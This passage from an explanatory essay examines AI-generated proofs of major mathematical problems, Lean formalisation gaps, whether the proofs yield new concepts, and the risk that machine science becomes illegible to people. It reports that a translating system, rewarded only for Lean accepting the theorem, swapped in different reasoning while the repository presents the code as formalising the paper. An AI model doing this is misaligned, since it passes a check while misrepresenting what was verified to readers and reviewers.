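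Bastounis and colleagues detail two mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code. The first is in an estimate of how large the result of a certain operation can be, given how smoothly the input varies. The paper claims that it is enough to control four more derivatives of the input than of the result, but the Lean theorems require five, so they prove something weaker. The second is in an estimate involving pressure, where the code reaches a different bound by a different argument, and neither bound can easily replace the other.

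This happens because the translating system succeeds as soon as Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. The test does not reward it for keeping the original reasoning, and if that reasoning is faulty, the system has to find different reasoning. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen doubts that the problem is fatal, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

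Readers who want to learn from the proof will look for its concepts in the paper, but Lean has checked only the code. A lemma in the paper can differ in content from its counterpart in the code, even though the repository presents one as a formalisation of the other. Bastounis and colleagues add that translating the code back into English would not solve the problem by itself, since someone would have to check that translation too.

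They also argue that faithful translation is harder in general than any problem a computer can solve, because resolving an ambiguity in a text may require settling a mathematical question that no algorithm can settle. This limits methods meant to work for every text, but leaves open how hard a particular paper is to translate. The researchers managed to compare these two passages, though they found the work slow and delicate.

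### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

There is no documented case yet of a new concept originating in one of these proofs. The Navier–Stokes code contains unfamiliar names, but those that Bastounis and colleagues explain stand for ordinary things. A "derivativeWord", for example, is a list of true-or-false entries that specifies in which of two directions to take each derivative. The arguments they describe also rely on well-known tools, such as Hölder's inequality. However, they examined only small parts of the proof, and a new concept could be hard to recognise in a text that nobody has fully understood.

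Other results seem to build on structures that people had already made. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s, but that there is no comparable work to start from on the other half of the problem, which the proof does not address. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Jeannot describes the method as an application of algebraic number theory that nobody had thought of, so the model used existing tools in a new way.

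People have checked some of the results more thoroughly than others. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists declared that they were satisfied with the Yang–Mills result, having checked that the statement in the roughly million-line Lean code corresponds to the problem. They do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not released. The company has released its model's work on the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about turning a needle in the smallest possible space, and on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast algorithms can be. Outside experts still have to work out what those two results mean.

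OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, and withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. Of the remaining 719 main results, 300 have a Lean formalisation. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified that proof. Researchers announced a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations on the same day, but nobody outside the team has checked it.

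Cao and Yang offer a criterion that researchers could use to search this material for new concepts. A new concept should save more in the tasks where it is useful than it costs to define:

*length of the definition + total length of the solutions with it < total length of the solutions without it*.

A definition that takes 20 lines and shortens each of ten proofs by 5 lines passes this test, since it saves 50 lines in all. Cao and Yang also require that the concept make it possible to solve some problems that were previously too hard to solve with the available effort. Lean code makes the first condition fairly easy to check, because a program can count how often a definition recurs and how much longer the proofs would be without it. Reuse across unrelated problems would be especially interesting. A definition could pass and still not interest people, and Cao and Yang warn that the value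 of a concept such as entropy may only become clear later, in work that the concept makes possible.

### Whether people could still follow machine science

Asimov Press uses the term *legibility problem* for the danger that AI systems will produce knowledge that people cannot understand. The systems might express it in concepts that don't correspond to ours, or in a form better suited to other AI systems than to human readers. Asimov Press compares this with chess, where players trust the best programs without always understanding their moves. Jeannot makes the same comparison and worries that science could end up with theories that predict accurately but that no human can understand. Scientists who understand a theory can find errors in it, extend it by analogy and recognise when it no longer applies. Without that understanding, they might have to rely on AI to explain theories as well as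 produce them.

The comparison with chess is imperfect, because people can test a chess program in thousands of quick games under fixed rules. They can check a theory about the climate or a slow disease only much later, when conditions may have changed. Predictive success is therefore weaker evidence for a theory in such fields, and it matters more that someone can recognise the theory's limits.

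On the other hand, people often make good use of things they only partly understand. The essay mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for decades without fully knowing how it works. They could do so because they had legible evidence, including who took the drug, how much and what happened to them. Similarly, doctors might be able to treat trell if they had a reliable test for it and a trial of a treatment, even if nobody could say what trell was. They would have more difficulty with a patient unlike those in the trial.

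Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, they expect AI to be very good at exploring the "adjacent possible", the ideas that existing knowledge already makes available, while people continue to create new conceptual frameworks. They also think that language models reconstruct concepts that people recognise as human. If this division of labour lasts, AI will seldom produce concepts that scientists cannot understand. But the prediction is based on what current systems can do, and it may not hold for later ones.

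Jimenez and colleagues do not think existing institutions can cope unaided. Peer review depends on human referees, who cannot read manuscripts as fast as machines can produce them. Jimenez and colleagues want scientific institutions to put more weight on verification, accountability and interpretability, and to reward understanding instead of the number of papers. These reforms would help with the 719 manuscripts, which mainly lack careful readers. They would help less with a category like trell, because a referee with unlimited time might still not know what the word meant.

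Asimov Press recommends building systems that explain discoveries, as well as new places to store and question AI findings. Results so far suggest this could work well in mathematics. Gómez-Serrano thinks the Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after serious rewriting, and a reader who doubts a step in the rewritten version can ask for a proof of that step. Machines are also already good at translating human proofs into formal code. The Indian Express reports that in September Anthropic's Claude turned a simplified version of the existing proof of Fermat's last theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how to pack spheres, had taken people about 20 years of combined work.

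An explanation of a learned category in biology would be harder to trust than one in mathematics, because no proof checker could confirm it. Researchers would have to test whether people could use the explanation to sort new cases correctly.

Terence Tao described a different worry in a lecture in October 2026. He compares open problems to lighthouses that help mathematicians find their way around a subject, and believes that failed attempts to solve them can teach more than the final solution. Such attempts have also produced new vocabulary. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer introduced "ideal numbers" when ordinary factorisation failed in the number systems he was studying, and they led to one of the central concepts of modern algebra. If machines use existing tools to solve a problem before people have struggled with it for long, mathematicians may gain fewer new concepts, rather than many that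 they can't understand.
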